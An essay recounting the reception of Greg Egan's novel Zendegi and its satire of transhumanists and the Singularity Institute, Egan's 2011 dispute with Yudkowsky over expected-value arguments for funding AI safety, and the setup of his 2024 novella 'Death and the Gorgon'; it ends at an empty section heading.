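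Martin is also an obvious counterexample to the charge that Egan can only write mouthpieces. The novel ends with Nasim deciding that the copy of Martin should never have existed, and Egan plainly agrees with her. Yet he gives Martin half the book and good reasons for what he does, and makes him sympathetic. Egan can write a full character who is making a mistake, but he didn't make the effort for Caplan or Esch, who have a few pages between them.

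The same reviewer was also disappointed by the rest of the novel, writing that it "never delivers the emotional impact that it promises" because Egan's characterisation isn't good enough for the story. One LessWrong reader picked out this verdict, complaining that it was hard to find under all the clever analysis. The reviewer also endorsed Ned Beauman's description of the book in the magazine *SFX* as a "tepid meditation on fatherhood and Middle Eastern democracy". Beauman's review, which is on GamesRadar+, contrasts the opening of Egan's *Distress*, where doctors briefly revive a murder victim so that he can name his killers, with that of *Zendegi*, where a man asks his downstairs neighbour how to turn LPs into MP3s. Beauman thought the *Zendegi* opening read a bit like a parody of a boring way to start a book.

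Other reviewers found Egan's characters convincing. Letson wrote that when Egan turns to ordinary people in a world close to ours, "he will break your heart". Sauvé, in *Zendegi, Greg Egan*, singled out the novel's attention to its characters. Caplan is a thin character, but that doesn't settle the reviewers' disagreement about whether Egan could write people well at all.

### What other reviewers made of the satire

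Most reviewers treated the mockery as a minor part of the novel. Gizmodo's *With “Zendegi,” Greg Egan plunges us into the techno-future of Iran* described the book as two parallel stories, Martin's and Nasim's. In PopMatters, David Maine praised Egan for taking science fiction into Iran's street demonstrations and sitting rooms.

Miller, in Strange Horizons, gave the satire more space than most reviewers did and enjoyed it. He found that the novel took a "fairly dim view" of attempts at immortality and of the prospect of a singularity caused by AI. He noticed Egan preaching only in single sentences, such as those about vegetarianism, Australia's detention camps for immigrants, and officials who refuse to admit that atheists exist. He didn't count the jokes about the Bootstrap Project as preaching. He also didn't think the book was hostile to science, and he compared Egan's move towards the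 present with that of William Gibson, who had gradually given up cyberspace futures for novels about the present-day world.

In *Locus*, Letson covered Caplan and the Project in one long sentence that also listed the mullahs, the saboteurs who object to enslaving software, and the "fringe crazies" with bombs. He called Caplan just "the rich nerd". On this reading, Caplan and the Project's believers are among the many groups that want something from Nasim's research, and they serve the plot by making Martin's request harder to grant. Letson also noted that Egan had been writing angry satire about contemporary matters for years, in early stories such as "The Moral Virologist". Readers who knew only the far-future novels had more reason to be surprised by the satire in *Zendegi*.

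Chris Hibbert (2011), reviewing the novel for *Prometheus*, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, didn't mention Caplan or the Project. He thought the themes related to liberty were "sparse and limited". This is strange for a libertarian, since the Project has five billion dollars and intends to put the whole planet under a ruler nobody can remove. Perhaps he considered the Project too silly to count as a threat.

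Hibbert's main complaint was that Egan had dodged the question of what rights artificial minds should have. Because the copy of Martin isn't good enough, nobody has to decide what people would owe to a better one. The protesters can be content with a promise to keep the proxies simple, and nothing stops another company from going further. That last objection is a fairly serious problem for the ending. Churchland's excuse for funding the Project was that somebody would build a superintelligence anyway, and Egan treats it as a joke. But the same argument can be made against Nasim's decision to stop, and the novel doesn't give her an answer to it.

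Transhumanists who reviewed the book could simply enjoy the technology. Prisco introduced his February 2011 review for *H+ Magazine* by describing the novel as a possible scenario for the early development of uploading. He had gone back to the chapters on the uprising because they reminded him of the news from Egypt, where the government had shut down the internet.

A blogger who had read most of Egan was much more pleased by the mockery than the LessWrong reviewer. *A transhumanist pauses* (2011) calls Caplan "unpleasant (but not inaccurate)" and the novel a shot across the bows of the transhumanist project. The blogger counted three snubs: a personal one in Caplan, a technical one in the difficulty of Nasim's work, which puts digital salvation a long way off, and an ethical one in the suggestion that reaching a transhumanist paradise would probably involve exploiting a great many enslaved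 proxies. Egan's earlier novels had made him look like a leading member of the "Singularity-awaiting masses", so the blogger hadn't expected this and found it "most enjoyable".

The ethical snub would matter most to a serious transhumanist, and it has nothing to do with Caplan's manners. It is also the least certain, since Nasim is sure that her footballer isn't conscious and nothing in the novel proves her wrong.

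### The LessWrong thread

LessWrong discussed the satire in the second half of 2010. Risto Saarelma had found the review through another member, Kobayashi, and the post's author thought it deserved its own thread. Several commenters joked about Roko's basilisk, which Yudkowsky had deleted that July. The discussion continued for years, and one reply uses the name MIRI, which the institute adopted only in 2013.

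Many commenters had read only the extract, not the novel. The extract includes Caplan's speech at the door, the first half of Churchland's pitch and the fate of the five billion dollars. It leaves out Esch, which is presumably why nobody in the thread objected to his guarantee of benignity.

Commenters talked about Caplan instead. The most thoughtful comment came from a reader who had finished the book and thought Egan had a "far mode" view of Overcoming Bias. Hanson had popularized that phrase on the blog, drawing on a psychological theory that people think about distant things in simple, abstract terms and about near things in detail. The reader wrote that, from far enough away, the community could look "homogenous, selfish, and highly competent".

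The reader made the unusual complaint that Egan's satire made rationalists look too competent. Caplan has no akrasia, LessWrong's favourite word for failing to do what you have decided you ought to do. The rationalists this reader knew were more like somebody struggling to write a few useful pages a day about an important problem before time ran out. Most of them weren't millionaires like Caplan either, and a satirist who had spent an evening with them might have made fun of their procrastination instead.

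This reader also thought that a phone call, or a visit to a LessWrong meetup, would have shown Egan that they mostly agreed on basic issues. That seems doubtful, since Egan had argued with transhumanists on Blackford's blog in 2008 and still went on to create the character Caplan. But those were different people, and an online argument is less likely than a meetup to reveal agreement.

The more interesting complaint was that Egan was making fun of people who already shared his worries. The same reader took the novel to be calling these people crazy while also warning that AI modelled on brains was "morally dangerous and could go horribly wrong". But warnings like that were part of what had attracted clever people to LessWrong.

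The question is a good one, but it conflates two dangers. Egan worries mainly about the harm people could do to software minds, such as creating conscious ones by accident or copying only the parts of a man that a scanner can capture. The institute worried mainly that AI would harm people. There was some overlap, since Yudkowsky had written on Overcoming Bias in December 2008 that an AI might create and destroy conscious people merely by simulating them in too much detail. Still, someone can fear the first danger and think the second is nonsense, as Egan more or less did, because Nasim's proxies could suffer without an AI takeoff.

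Another reader who had finished the novel agreed that it contained a little mockery but found it funny, even flattering. He wouldn't take it personally, and doubted that Yudkowsky would. He thought the book was OK, but preferred Egan's fiction about the far future.

Another member of the thread thought Egan might be right. He hadn't read the book, but from the extract he gathered that it portrayed the movement as a conspiracy to live off nonconformists' money, hidden under a mass of writing about rationality and topped off with FOOM. He argued that humans are our only example of a general intelligence, and that it isn't clear what a superhuman one would be. He also argued that discovery depends on stumbling on things nobody was looking for, so a machine that pursued its goals with perfect efficiency might miss what a noisier mind would find. He mentioned an experiment in which pigeons did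 better than people at the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors on a game show. He wouldn't bet his money that a godlike intelligence was about to bootstrap itself into existence.

The pigeon comparison doesn't support his argument much. The pigeons did well because they tried both options many times and settled on the one that worked better, and a machine can do that faster. But it does show why trial and error matters, which is a problem for anyone who expects an AI to get by with very little of it.

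Some of the satire in the same thread was considerably wilder than Egan's. One member said he was thinking of writing a story in which people in a ruined world search for Roko's deleted post, believing it holds the key to defeating a tyrannical superintelligence. Another commenter's story is set in 4110, when archaeologists on Mars find an old rover whose memory reveals that twenty-first-century people burned their books and killed their academics to stop Roko's idea from spreading. A video shows a man under siege by a Singularity Institute assault team. The archaeologists are horrified, because every child in 4110 knows that a hard takeoff is impossible. The story's moral is that the real risk is taking mere ideas too seriously.

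Another member replied quite gently that whenever he had imagined something he cared about escalating into a war, he had later realised that he was in an "affective death spiral". This was LessWrong's term for a strong feeling that feeds on itself until it distorts everything around it, and members could apply it to the community's own enthusiasts as well as to their critics.

Egan's jokes were already popular on LessWrong. A commenter pointed out that one of the site's highest-voted comments was a line from Egan's "Crystal Nights", in which a character says that the modern version of Pascal's Wager is "sucking up to as many Transhumanists as possible", in case one of them turns into God. Pascal argued that it was prudent to believe in God because the possible reward was infinite. The rationalists who upvoted the line evidently recognised the kind of person it mocked but didn't think it applied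 to them.

Egan's targets were also harder to spot than the post suggests. One reader had read all of Egan's work before discovering LessWrong, and had recently read *Zendegi*, but didn't connect the novel with the site until he saw the thread.

### Did Egan inspire the people he mocked?

In the thread's best-known quip, a commenter wrote that Egan had "(partially)" made his own monster, since *Permutation City* and *Diaspora* had probably helped to inspire the founders to set up the Singularity Institute ten years earlier.

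Another member couldn't see how. He had read both novels around 2005 and was struck by the absence of AI. The reply was that the novels supplied the setting. They showed a population of mostly uploaded people and others born as software, and treated this as normal life instead of lamenting the loss of the body. According to the reply, the ideas about AI and the Singularity came from Vernor Vinge, while Egan showed that "the place where SIAI wants to go can be inhabitable".

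Some of the discussion that followed was about who deserved credit. One participant insisted that Vinge had merely followed the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, whose *Golem XIV* features a supercomputer that outgrows its makers. Another replied that I. J. Good's 1965 paper came before Lem's book, and that the early institute had talked a great deal about Vinge and hardly ever about Lem. The first participant also denied that Egan was a materialist, because his fiction includes computers without hardware and universes that run on pure mathematics. His opponent stopped using the word but still argued that Egan's minds follow rules with no exceptions, while a lot of otherwise careful science fiction resorts to magic when it gets to the mind.

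Yudkowsky's own remarks settle the main question. His praise of *Permutation City* shows only that he admired it. The stronger evidence is in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he said, within a year or so of founding the institute, that a passage in *Diaspora* had affected his thinking about the Singularity. *Diaspora* had come out in 1997, so the dates are consistent with that influence.

But one commenter noted that Yudkowsky had quoted the passage as an example of something that shouldn't happen. This doesn't make the influence smaller, since his whole project was about avoiding bad outcomes and would naturally borrow a vivid warning from a novelist. It makes the joke about the monster less apt, though, because Yudkowsky had learned from Egan to worry, at least on that point, and Egan then mocked his institute as people who never worried enough.

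Egan also influenced less prominent rationalists. In 2011 another LessWrong member wrote that he was introduced to transhumanist ideas by a "mind-altering idea shotgun titled *Permutation City*".

Egan's responsibility for the ideas he satirizes in Zendegi depends on the idea. The Bootstrap Project's argument about machines that design better machines goes back to Good and Vinge, so he isn't responsible for that one. Caplan is much closer to being Egan's own creation, because the people in real life who longed for uploading had quite often read about it in his books. But Egan had never presented uploading as something a man could buy by turning up on a stranger's doorstep with half a million dollars.

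Some commenters went on to ask whether this happens to every thinker with followers. The reader who had complained about "far mode" listed students of Socrates among the Thirty Tyrants of Athens, Aristotle as tutor to Alexander the Great, Nietzsche and the Nazis, and Alan Greenspan in Ayn Rand's circle. This reader suspected that thinkers often wouldn't be fans of the movements that claim them. On this account, Egan had noticed what was happening and was distancing himself early because he expected it to end badly.

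The list is fun, but its cases were chosen because they are notorious. The reader admitted being unsure there was "real meat there" and supplied an exception, Thomas More's *Utopia*, which inspired the Spanish official Vasco de Quiroga in governing Michoacán. Another member objected that John Stuart Mill had surely influenced liberalism, which hadn't turned out so badly, and that Nietzsche's sister had edited his notes to suit her politics. Egan is better judged by whether he objected to the movement before it did anything he could be blamed for, and he did. He was just as rude about transhumanists who had never read him.

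### Hanson's post and the argument over copies

Hanson, who by then ran the blog Egan was mocking, also wrote about the novel, in a post called "Egan's Zendegi". Commenters soon moved on from Nate Caplan to who gets to become more than human and what happens when people can copy themselves.

One commenter thought it morally airtight that the ability to "transcend" shouldn't depend on wealth. An opponent tried to show that this position became absurd once minds could be copied. In the opponent's example, two people have the same resources, but one creates 4,000 descendants and the other creates two, and each divides their resources equally among their descendants. If it is unjust for anyone to be poorer because of an accident of birth, then justice seems to require taking from the two descendants and giving to the 4,000.

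Suppose each founder has $8 million to divide among his descendants. One founder's two descendants get $4 million each, and the other's 4,000 get $2,000 each. If everyone then shares the money equally, all 4,002 end up with about $3,998. The family of the founder who copied himself most now holds 99.95 per cent of the total, almost double what he started with, though he only had to press a button. Anyone who expected such a rule would start copying himself at once.

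The first commenter answered that he had been talking only about the price of upgrades, not about welfare for copies, who could work for their living. That limited claim holds. A government can pay for every person to be uploaded once, just as it can pay for every child to go to school, without promising anything to copies made later, so nobody would gain by copying themselves.

His position is open to objection, however. At the half a million dollars Caplan offers Nasim, uploading everyone alive in 2010 would have cost about fifty times that year's world output. For the price to fall, someone rich will probably have to pay the high price first. Egan's doorstep scene makes such a customer look ridiculous, but it doesn't show that turning him away would help anyone poorer. The best argument against Caplan is that uploading wasn't for sale.

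Hanson had thought about these problems more than most of his commenters. His essay "If Uploads Come First" (1994) predicts that cheap copying would drive wages down sharply. He later told a critic that he wasn't indifferent to the people this would hurt. He disapproved of the inequality that would arise if some people failed to insure themselves against the change, and he had recommended that politicians tax uploads and copies rather than ban them, and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. He also noted that if you count each copy as a person, this tax takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich. In the example above, the tax would fall on people with $2,000.

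The real Hanson was asking what a fair society would do about millions of cheap workers who are also people. Egan's Cis-Humanist League asks something similar about the proxies, but Caplan never does.

Others beneath the post complained about science fiction in general. One wrote that authors use their characters as puppets for themselves "and the strawmen they fight". The review quoted on LessWrong had made nearly the same criticism of Egan. A commenter who was trying to publish his own transhumanist novel was tired of stories in which only villains want to be more than human. He agreed that such books let readers visit a very different world and return feeling smug, with all their old beliefs intact.

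The description fits many fantasy novels but not *Zendegi*, where Nasim never turns against uploading itself. A reader who begins the novel believing that a loving father could leave a useful copy of himself to his son will doubt it by the end.

One commenter, TJIC, had made the opposite mistake from the reviewer, giving up on an Egan novel because he took a conspiracy theory in it for the author's own opinion. Years later someone explained, "for the sake of posterity", that the theory was false and that only one character had considered it, and very briefly.

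Some comments in the thread were abusive. One commenter compared Hanson's achievements with Yudkowsky's and said Yudkowsky had perhaps worked out that he could just talk people into giving him money to "work on AI". The commenter offered no evidence that Yudkowsky was insincere. The novel leaves the same accusation open about Esch, and it soon appeared in the comments of a blog that Yudkowsky helped to build.

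### The critics who loved it

The rationalists' declared opponents have enjoyed these scenes most. Members of SneerClub, a Reddit forum that existed to make fun of the community, shared five excerpts from *Zendegi* more than a decade after its publication, under headings such as "Fast Take-off is Inevitable" and, for Esch's interview, "Fifteen-Years Later, Fast Take-off is Inevitably Even More Inevitable". One reader said the passages expressed his thoughts about AI better than he could have, and wondered how he had missed the novel for so long.

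They were more certain of Egan's targets than the LessWrong readers were. One assumed that many rationalists must have felt badly hurt, as if William Gibson or Bruce Sterling had stabbed them. Another thought it must sting Yudkowsky that the author of his favourite novel had done this. The reviewer had predicted that the targets would hardly feel it, and the 2010 thread supports this prediction. Most of the people in it sound amused, a few sound wistful, and one agrees with Egan.

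SneerClub and LessWrong did agree that Egan had influenced the rationalists. One critic, who called Egan his favourite science fiction author, remarked that much of what rationalists obsess over seemed derivative, because they were taking too seriously ideas that Egan had written novels about thirty years before. This is the "monster" theory without the affection, and it has the same weakness, because the hard takeoff, the idea the critics found funniest, did not come from Egan.

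They also read the satire too broadly. Their second excerpt is Mike's proposal to abridge Proust and Melville, which they took as mockery of rationalists who don't read books. But Mike is Nasim's colleague and has no connection with Caplan or the Project. Egan was making fun of a clever person who thinks that what matters about a book is whatever the reader remembers, a view shared by plenty of neuroscientists and perhaps some rationalists.

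The excerpts gave SneerClub the scene that LessWrong's extract had left out. Its readers saw Esch's guarantee, but they had no reason to look for a defence, and none of them remarked that Yudkowsky had taught the reverse. LessWrong readers had good reason to defend him, but they were arguing about a millionaire's personality. Between them, the two groups had read the whole satire, yet neither challenged the guarantee, which was its most unfair line.

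The critics had a serious objection, which they made more fully elsewhere. *LessWrong against scientific rationality*, a SneerClub thread, takes its title from a 2015 blog post by Topher Hallquist, who claimed that attacking mainstream scientific rationality had always been the point of the Sequences, the long series of essays Yudkowsky wrote for the two blogs. A forum member saw this attack as a key part of the argument for FOOM, because if experiments are mostly a crutch for poor reasoners, a sufficiently good reasoner can work out physics without them and become powerful very quickly.

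Yudkowsky had claimed less than that, but the forum member found the same weak point as the Overcoming Bias reader who brought up the Large Hadron Collider in 2008.

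## Egan's 2011 comments on Friendly AI as a cause for donors

About ten months after *Zendegi* came out, Egan criticised Yudkowsky again, this time on Azimuth, the blog of the mathematical physicist John Baez. Baez and Egan had co-written a paper on quantum gravity in 2002. In the summer of 2010, Baez had decided to give up that sort of work and do something about the environment. He was interviewing people, including Yudkowsky, to help him decide what to do.

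### Yudkowsky's case against environmentalism

Baez published the interview in three parts in the spring of 2011. Near the end, he said he believed a mass extinction was under way and worried that AI might arrive too late to help, so perhaps he should work on short-term problems. Yudkowsky replied that timing shouldn't decide the matter.

Yudkowsky began with an experiment in which researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. He took this to mean that quantity doesn't affect our feelings, so anyone who wants to do good has to think deliberately about how much is at stake and how much one more person would add. He argued that saving species was a popular cause with plenty of researchers and money, while practically nobody worked on Friendly AI. He could see giving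 the next dollar to the environment if ten people were working on it and millions on Friendly AI.

He compared a future in which 95 per cent of species survive the century with one in which 80 per cent do, and thought this difference was small next to that between a universe full of thriving intelligent life and one without it. Even a large probability of saving those additional species was therefore "just about impossible to trade off against tiny probabilities" of securing the better universe. He concluded that "rational altruists should devote their marginal attentions" to existential risks, Bostrom's term for dangers that could end intelligent life or permanently destroy part of its potential, and his career advice to Baez was "not environmentalism".

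The LessWrong post *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* accepted the principle but objected that ordinary events also affect the risk of extinction. Global warming, for example, changes societies in ways that can make extinction more or less likely. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this, saying that a short-term problem might have some effect on existential risk, but that anyone counting on that effect should discount it, probably heavily.

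### Egan's two comments

Baez ended the interview with "Ably argued!" When a reader asked for a fuller response, he gave one in a blog post on 24 April. The LessWrong thread *What To Do* quotes parts of that post and discusses the comments below it, including Egan's.

Egan wrote that Yudkowsky and Bostrom's strategy was to "contrive probabilities for immensely unlikely scenarios" and adjust the figures until working on their "pet projects", or donating to them, ranked above everything else. He thought the strategy also appealed to people's vanity by offering them a chance to save the universe. He called their attempt to tell rational altruists what to do with their time and money "just laughable", and told Baez it was a shame to have given it so much air time.

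In this comment, Egan accused Yudkowsky and Bostrom of choosing the answer first and the numbers afterwards. He did not accuse anyone of wasting money, although in *Zendegi* a donor's billions are spent on padded salaries.

In a second comment, Egan wrote that all of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI were "just appeals to intuition of various kinds", and that the counter-arguments were too. He was happy for Yudkowsky to live by his own hunches, but saw no reason for anyone else to accept Yudkowsky's "land-grabs" on words like "rationality" and "altruism" merely because nobody could prove his probabilities wrong. He added that there was an almost limitless supply of people who think the world must either follow their ideas or spend a lifetime refuting them.

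This is a fair point about the burden of proof. Someone who asks strangers for their money or careers has to give them a reason, and "you can't show I'm wrong" isn't one. But if both sides have only intuition, Egan's "immensely unlikely" is also an intuition, and he stated it just as confidently.

### A donor's sum

Egan was attacking an argument based on expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. A donor who reasons this way gives to whichever cause has the highest expected value.

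Suppose a donor has a million dollars. A medical charity that saves one life for every $5,000 would save 200 people with it. If an AI disaster is coming, giving the money to an AI safety group instead has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it. About seven billion people were alive in 2011, so if the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent, the expected number of lives saved is 0.1 × 0.000001 × 7 billion, or 700. The next table shows the results for lower estimates. Its last column adds future generations, assuming that a thousand times as many people will live if humanity survives.

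| Chance of an AI disaster | Medical charity | AI safety, people alive now | AI safety, with future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 700 | about 700,000 |
| 1% | 200 | 70 | about 70,000 |
| 0.001% | 200 | 0.07 | about 70 |

In the third column, AI safety wins at 10 per cent and loses at 1 per cent. The donor can't measure the difference between those two guesses, yet that difference decides where the money goes. The one-in-a-million figure is even less certain, and making it ten times smaller would also make AI safety lose. Baez had this kind of problem in mind when he agreed with Egan that multiplying a very large benefit by a very small probability is "a highly unstable way to make decisions".

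The last column, which includes future people, is less sensitive to the chance of disaster. The medical charity does better only if that chance is below about 0.003 per cent, so nobody needs to adjust the probability to get the result they want. But the same problem applies to the number of future people, which is also a guess and can be as large as anyone likes.

One supporter of the institute used this freedom openly. In the thread under *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, he wrote that expected utility "often grows faster than its probability shrinks". He said that if a galactic civilisation isn't valuable enough to outweigh the low odds, you can count everybody who might live until the end of time, and then the value will always outweigh them. Another reader replied that people may find it easier to imagine ever larger benefits than ever smaller probabilities, and that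 this made him sceptical of such arguments.

### Whether the charge fits Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky didn't think the scenario was unlikely. In the interview he gave no percentage for the risk, but said he would be "genuinely and deeply shocked" if AI took another century, barring a collapse of civilisation. When he answered Egan on the blog, he wrote that the odds of badly made AI wiping us out were "easily larger than 10%". He said that if somebody could make a good argument that they were under about 1 per cent, he would drop AI until people had dealt with the more realistic dangers. Even then, he would turn to other neglected existential risks, such as nanotechnology, rather than global warming.

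He had also been telling the institute's supporters not to argue the way Egan described. In a comment under the LessWrong post *People neglect small probability events*, he wrote that they should never answer "AI risks are small" with "but a small probability is still worth addressing". He thought this reply sounded like an attempt to avoid debating the probability, and like something people say when their case is weak. He said the risks were "not under 5%", and that anyone who claimed otherwise should get a direct answer. He had to keep repeating this, which suggests that some supporters did argue from tiny probabilities.

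Yudkowsky had even named the problem, in an earlier post called *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless he gets it. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number big enough to outweigh the improbability. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone should pay. He presented the case as exposing a fault in the usual way of calculating, and worried that an AI might have the same fault.

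This is compatible with Yudkowsky's remark to Baez about tiny probabilities, probably because the two concern different probabilities. A disaster may have a 10 per cent chance of happening while one mathematician has only a tiny chance of preventing it, as in the donor's sum. Egan called the scenario itself immensely unlikely, which Yudkowsky never accepted. But Yudkowsky did tell Baez that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome beats a large chance of a smaller one, so Egan didn't invent the argument.

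The claim that he adjusted the figures is weaker. The interview contained no figures to adjust, and he said what number would make him abandon the project, which someone fitting numbers to a pet project wouldn't normally do. But he offered no calculation for his 10 per cent. One LessWrong reader listed four readings of the 10 per cent claim, from the risk being "easily larger than 10%" down to there being a compelling argument that it is at least 1 per cent. The reader asked for calculations to support the weakest reading and a date for the claim.

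The charity evaluator GiveWell made a more careful version of Egan's objection when it interviewed the institute. Some people had argued that the project was worth funding even with an infinitesimal chance of success. GiveWell considered that a Pascal's Mugging and wouldn't endorse the institute until it had a credible team and a workable approach. This criticism applies however likely an AI disaster is, because it is about whether the institute could do anything to address one.

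### A small chance every year

In the *What To Do* thread, one commenter asked Egan whether he understood how "a small chance every year" can build into near certainty. The commenter expected people to find a way round most problems, accepting nuclear power when oil ran out and genetically modified crops when farming suffered. But he thought that carrying on as usual would include repeated attempts to build AI, and that there was no way round a runaway AI.

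If the chance of a runaway AI is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century safely is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of disaster. Even at one in a thousand a year, the chance of disaster over a century is nearly 10 per cent. An annual risk that most people would ignore can therefore add up to Yudkowsky's figure.

The answer was "If independent." The sum treats each year as a new roll of the same dice, but our uncertainty about AI may not work that way. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a runaway AI is possible at all and, if it is, a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody causes one. The chance for next year is still 1 per cent, but the total over a century can't exceed 10 per cent, because in the other 90 per cent of cases a runaway AI is impossible. Each year without one would also be slight evidence that it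 can't happen.

Egan's doubts were mostly of this kind, so the reply about yearly chances doesn't refute him. But the example doesn't help him much either, since few people would call a 10 per cent chance of extinction immensely unlikely.

### Whether it is all intuition

Some LessWrong readers tried to estimate the risk by more than intuition. One split it into steps: people will write a program with human-level intelligence that can modify itself; it will improve until nobody can predict what it does; it will escape from any confinement; and it will then be able to wipe out humanity if it "wanted" to. He couldn't imagine a rational person putting the combined probability below 12 per cent. The chance that we would destroy ourselves some other way first felt to him like less than 11 in 12. Together, these limits make the overall risk at least a twelfth of 12 per cent, or 1 per cent, the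 level below which Yudkowsky would have given up on AI.

Someone who gives each of the four steps a 50 per cent chance would get about 6 per cent, half his minimum of 12 per cent. Reaching that minimum takes about 59 per cent for each step, and he gave no reason why a sceptic couldn't go lower. The list also leaves out the probability that the AI's goals would lead it to kill us. The steps make it easier to see where people disagree, but the numbers still come from intuition, as Egan said.

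One member in the same thread pointed out that many basic procedures in computer science are already close to the best possible. His examples included computing the determinant, a number derived from a square table of other numbers. For a table with *n* rows, the simple method takes about *n*³ steps and the best known takes about *n*²·⁴. No method can take fewer than about *n*², because a program has to read every entry. Ignoring constant factors, a table with a thousand rows needs a billion steps by the simple method, about 16 million by the best known, and at least a million by any method. An AI that rewrote the software could therefore do the job at most about 16 times faster than the best known method. The member thought that limits like this made a rapid takeoff from software alone less likely.

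Another commenter replied that the skills in which people still greatly outperformed computers were probably far from any such limit. He estimated that the field of AI was about half a million hours old and said that computer elements could run a million times as fast as a brain. On that basis, an AI could repeat the field's history of thinking in half an hour. He allowed that this applied only to discoveries limited by how fast researchers think, not by how fast their computers run.

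So Egan was wrong to say that both sides had only intuition, because the limit on determinants has been proved. It is still a matter of judgement whether inventing things or outwitting people is more like calculating a determinant or more like the problems on which programs could still improve a great deal.

Egan didn't take part in that discussion, and some readers thought he was avoiding argument altogether. The reader who had discovered transhumanism through *Permutation City* complained that Egan had never defended cognitive universality and had resorted to derision. Someone in the thread also wrote a mock film trailer: "This spring... Greg Egan is... Above the Argument."

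### What Baez decided

XiXiDu, the LessWrong member who started the *What To Do* thread, thought that people like Baez, who understood the case for Friendly AI and still worked on something else, were rationalising. He suspected they couldn't bear the consequences of accepting that case. He admitted to the same fear, since he felt he would have to give up everything that didn't help. But he partly agreed with Egan that there is a limit to what anyone should do "in the name of mere logical implications".

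Others told him not to assume that people who disagree are rationalising, because they may have different estimates. One pointed out that the burden wasn't unique to AI, because anyone can save many lives by giving to health programmes in poor countries, and most people who take that seriously still keep their families, books and hobbies.

Baez accepted Yudkowsky's point about crowded fields but rejected his conclusion. When a reader joked that he had said "Ably argued!" and presumably gone back to his daily pursuits, Baez answered that he had already quit those. The interview had helped him decide against environmentalism "in the customary sense", and he wanted to do something new that used his forty years of mathematics. He wrote in his blog post that his Azimuth Project might "fall flat on its face" but was at least trying something unconventional. One part of the project was a theory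 of networks, which he hoped would help people understand complex systems.

*People neglect small probability events* quotes Baez's answer when he was asked what he would do with $100,000. He gave three reasons for not sending it to somewhere like the Singularity Institute. First, finding a long-shot project he trusted would take work he hadn't done. Second, "You shouldn't always maximize expected utility if you only live once", because averages matter most to somebody who can repeat a bet many times. Third, if the rules allowed, he would put the money in his retirement account without guilt, since security would free him to take useful risks.

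LessWrong readers thought the second reason was a mistake. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some quantity, which economists call utility. Utility already accounts for caution. A person who prefers a certain $40,000 to a 50% chance of $100,000 gets less than twice as much utility from $100,000 as from $40,000. On this view it makes no sense to be cautious about utility itself, even for a bet made only once.

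Baez conceded that he had put it badly, but replied that the theorem assumes a complete list of options and a ranking of them all, which somebody changing careers doesn't have. He still thought it could be reasonable to prefer a high chance of doing a small amount of good, such as teaching mathematics, to a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount. That preference is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't specify how much utility a person must attach to a million lives compared with one. But he would have to explain why each extra life he saves matters less to him.

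Baez hadn't changed his mind a year later. In GiveWell's *Notes from conversation with John Baez* (2012), he said that AI safety would be important one day but that climate change and resource shortages were more pressing. He saw no sign that strong AI was near, and he wasn't persuaded that AI risk deserved more money because so few people funded it. He also repeated that the theorem assumes far more computing power than real people have.

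### What Egan would do with $100,000

In his second comment on Azimuth, Egan noted with relief that Baez showed no sign of giving up productive work for Friendly AI, "or of selling a kidney" to fund it. Egan hoped to find time to contribute to the Azimuth Project or to get involved in refugee support again. He called these "Rare Disease for Cute Kitten" activities, after the imaginary charity Yudkowsky had used in the interview as an example of a cause that was more appealing than important.

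By then a LessWrong member had asked a number of well-known people how they would give away $100,000. Egan was one of the few who let him publish their answers, and the member posted Egan's below *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*. Egan said he would spend a week or two looking into research programmes in tropical medicine, to see whether $100,000 could make a significant difference to one of them. If he found no clear opportunity, he would give the money to Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity he already supported on a smaller scale. He didn't believe AI posed an "existential threat". He expected AI research to bring some benefits in the long run, but thought that $100,000 would have a negligible effect on their size or timing.

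Despite their quarrel, Egan thinks about donations much as Yudkowsky had asked Baez to. He asks how much good one more donation would do, is willing to spend time finding out, and looks first for a project where his money would matter more than it would in a large charity. A donation of $100,000 was tiny compared with the world's spending on AI research, but it would have been more than a tenth of the Singularity Institute's yearly budget, so Egan's point about its size doesn't count against the institute. He gave the institute nothing because he didn't believe in the danger it existed to prevent.

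## Egan's "Death and the Gorgon" and the renewed dispute

More than thirteen years after *Zendegi*, Egan returned to its believers in "Death and the Gorgon" (2024), a detective novella published in *Asimov's Science Fiction*. In this story the believers commit murder, and the plot concerns a charity that offers dying people a place in the far future.

"Death and the Gorgon" starts with a cave-in at a disused coal mine in Colorado, where a company named Vitrosophy keeps 107 frozen human heads for clients who hope somebody will revive them one day. Cryonics is also Nate Caplan's fallback in *Zendegi*. The heads thaw, and the night guard, Carl Hesse, dies under the rubble. He had taken the job because the cake shop he ran with his wife was struggling.

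The sheriff, Beth Andersen, phones the clients' relatives and learns that some clients won their places in a quarterly lottery for terminally ill people, run by a charity called Optimized Giving (OG). One father says OG drove his son, Aden Caruso, to suicide by giving him three months to use the prize. Beth finds another applicant online, Anna Grasso, a young woman with advanced cancer, and follows her to Dallas. Outside a bar, Anna takes out a gun. Beth shouts at her to drop it, and Anna kneels on the pavement in tears and asks, "How will I get to the future now?"

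OG uses the lottery to pay assassins. It sells contract killings and recruits dying people with no criminal record who will do anything for a place in the vault. A crime syndicate that had lost people to these killers brought down the vault's roof so that nobody who attacked the syndicate would reach paradise. The FBI comes to suspect as many as forty murders.

To catch OG making an offer, Beth borrows the old forum accounts of three former believers and has an AI police assistant named Sherlock write new posts in their style. Her deputy, Ken Osgood, plays one of them in person while Sherlock feeds him lines through an ear implant. OG's recruiter, who uses the name Hermes, asks Ken to prove his commitment by injecting himself with drug-resistant hepatitis. Ken does it, but the syringe holds only salt water. Later the FBI discovers that Aden Caruso never had cancer and had forged his test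 results to get into the lottery.

### From the Bootstrap Project to Optimized Giving

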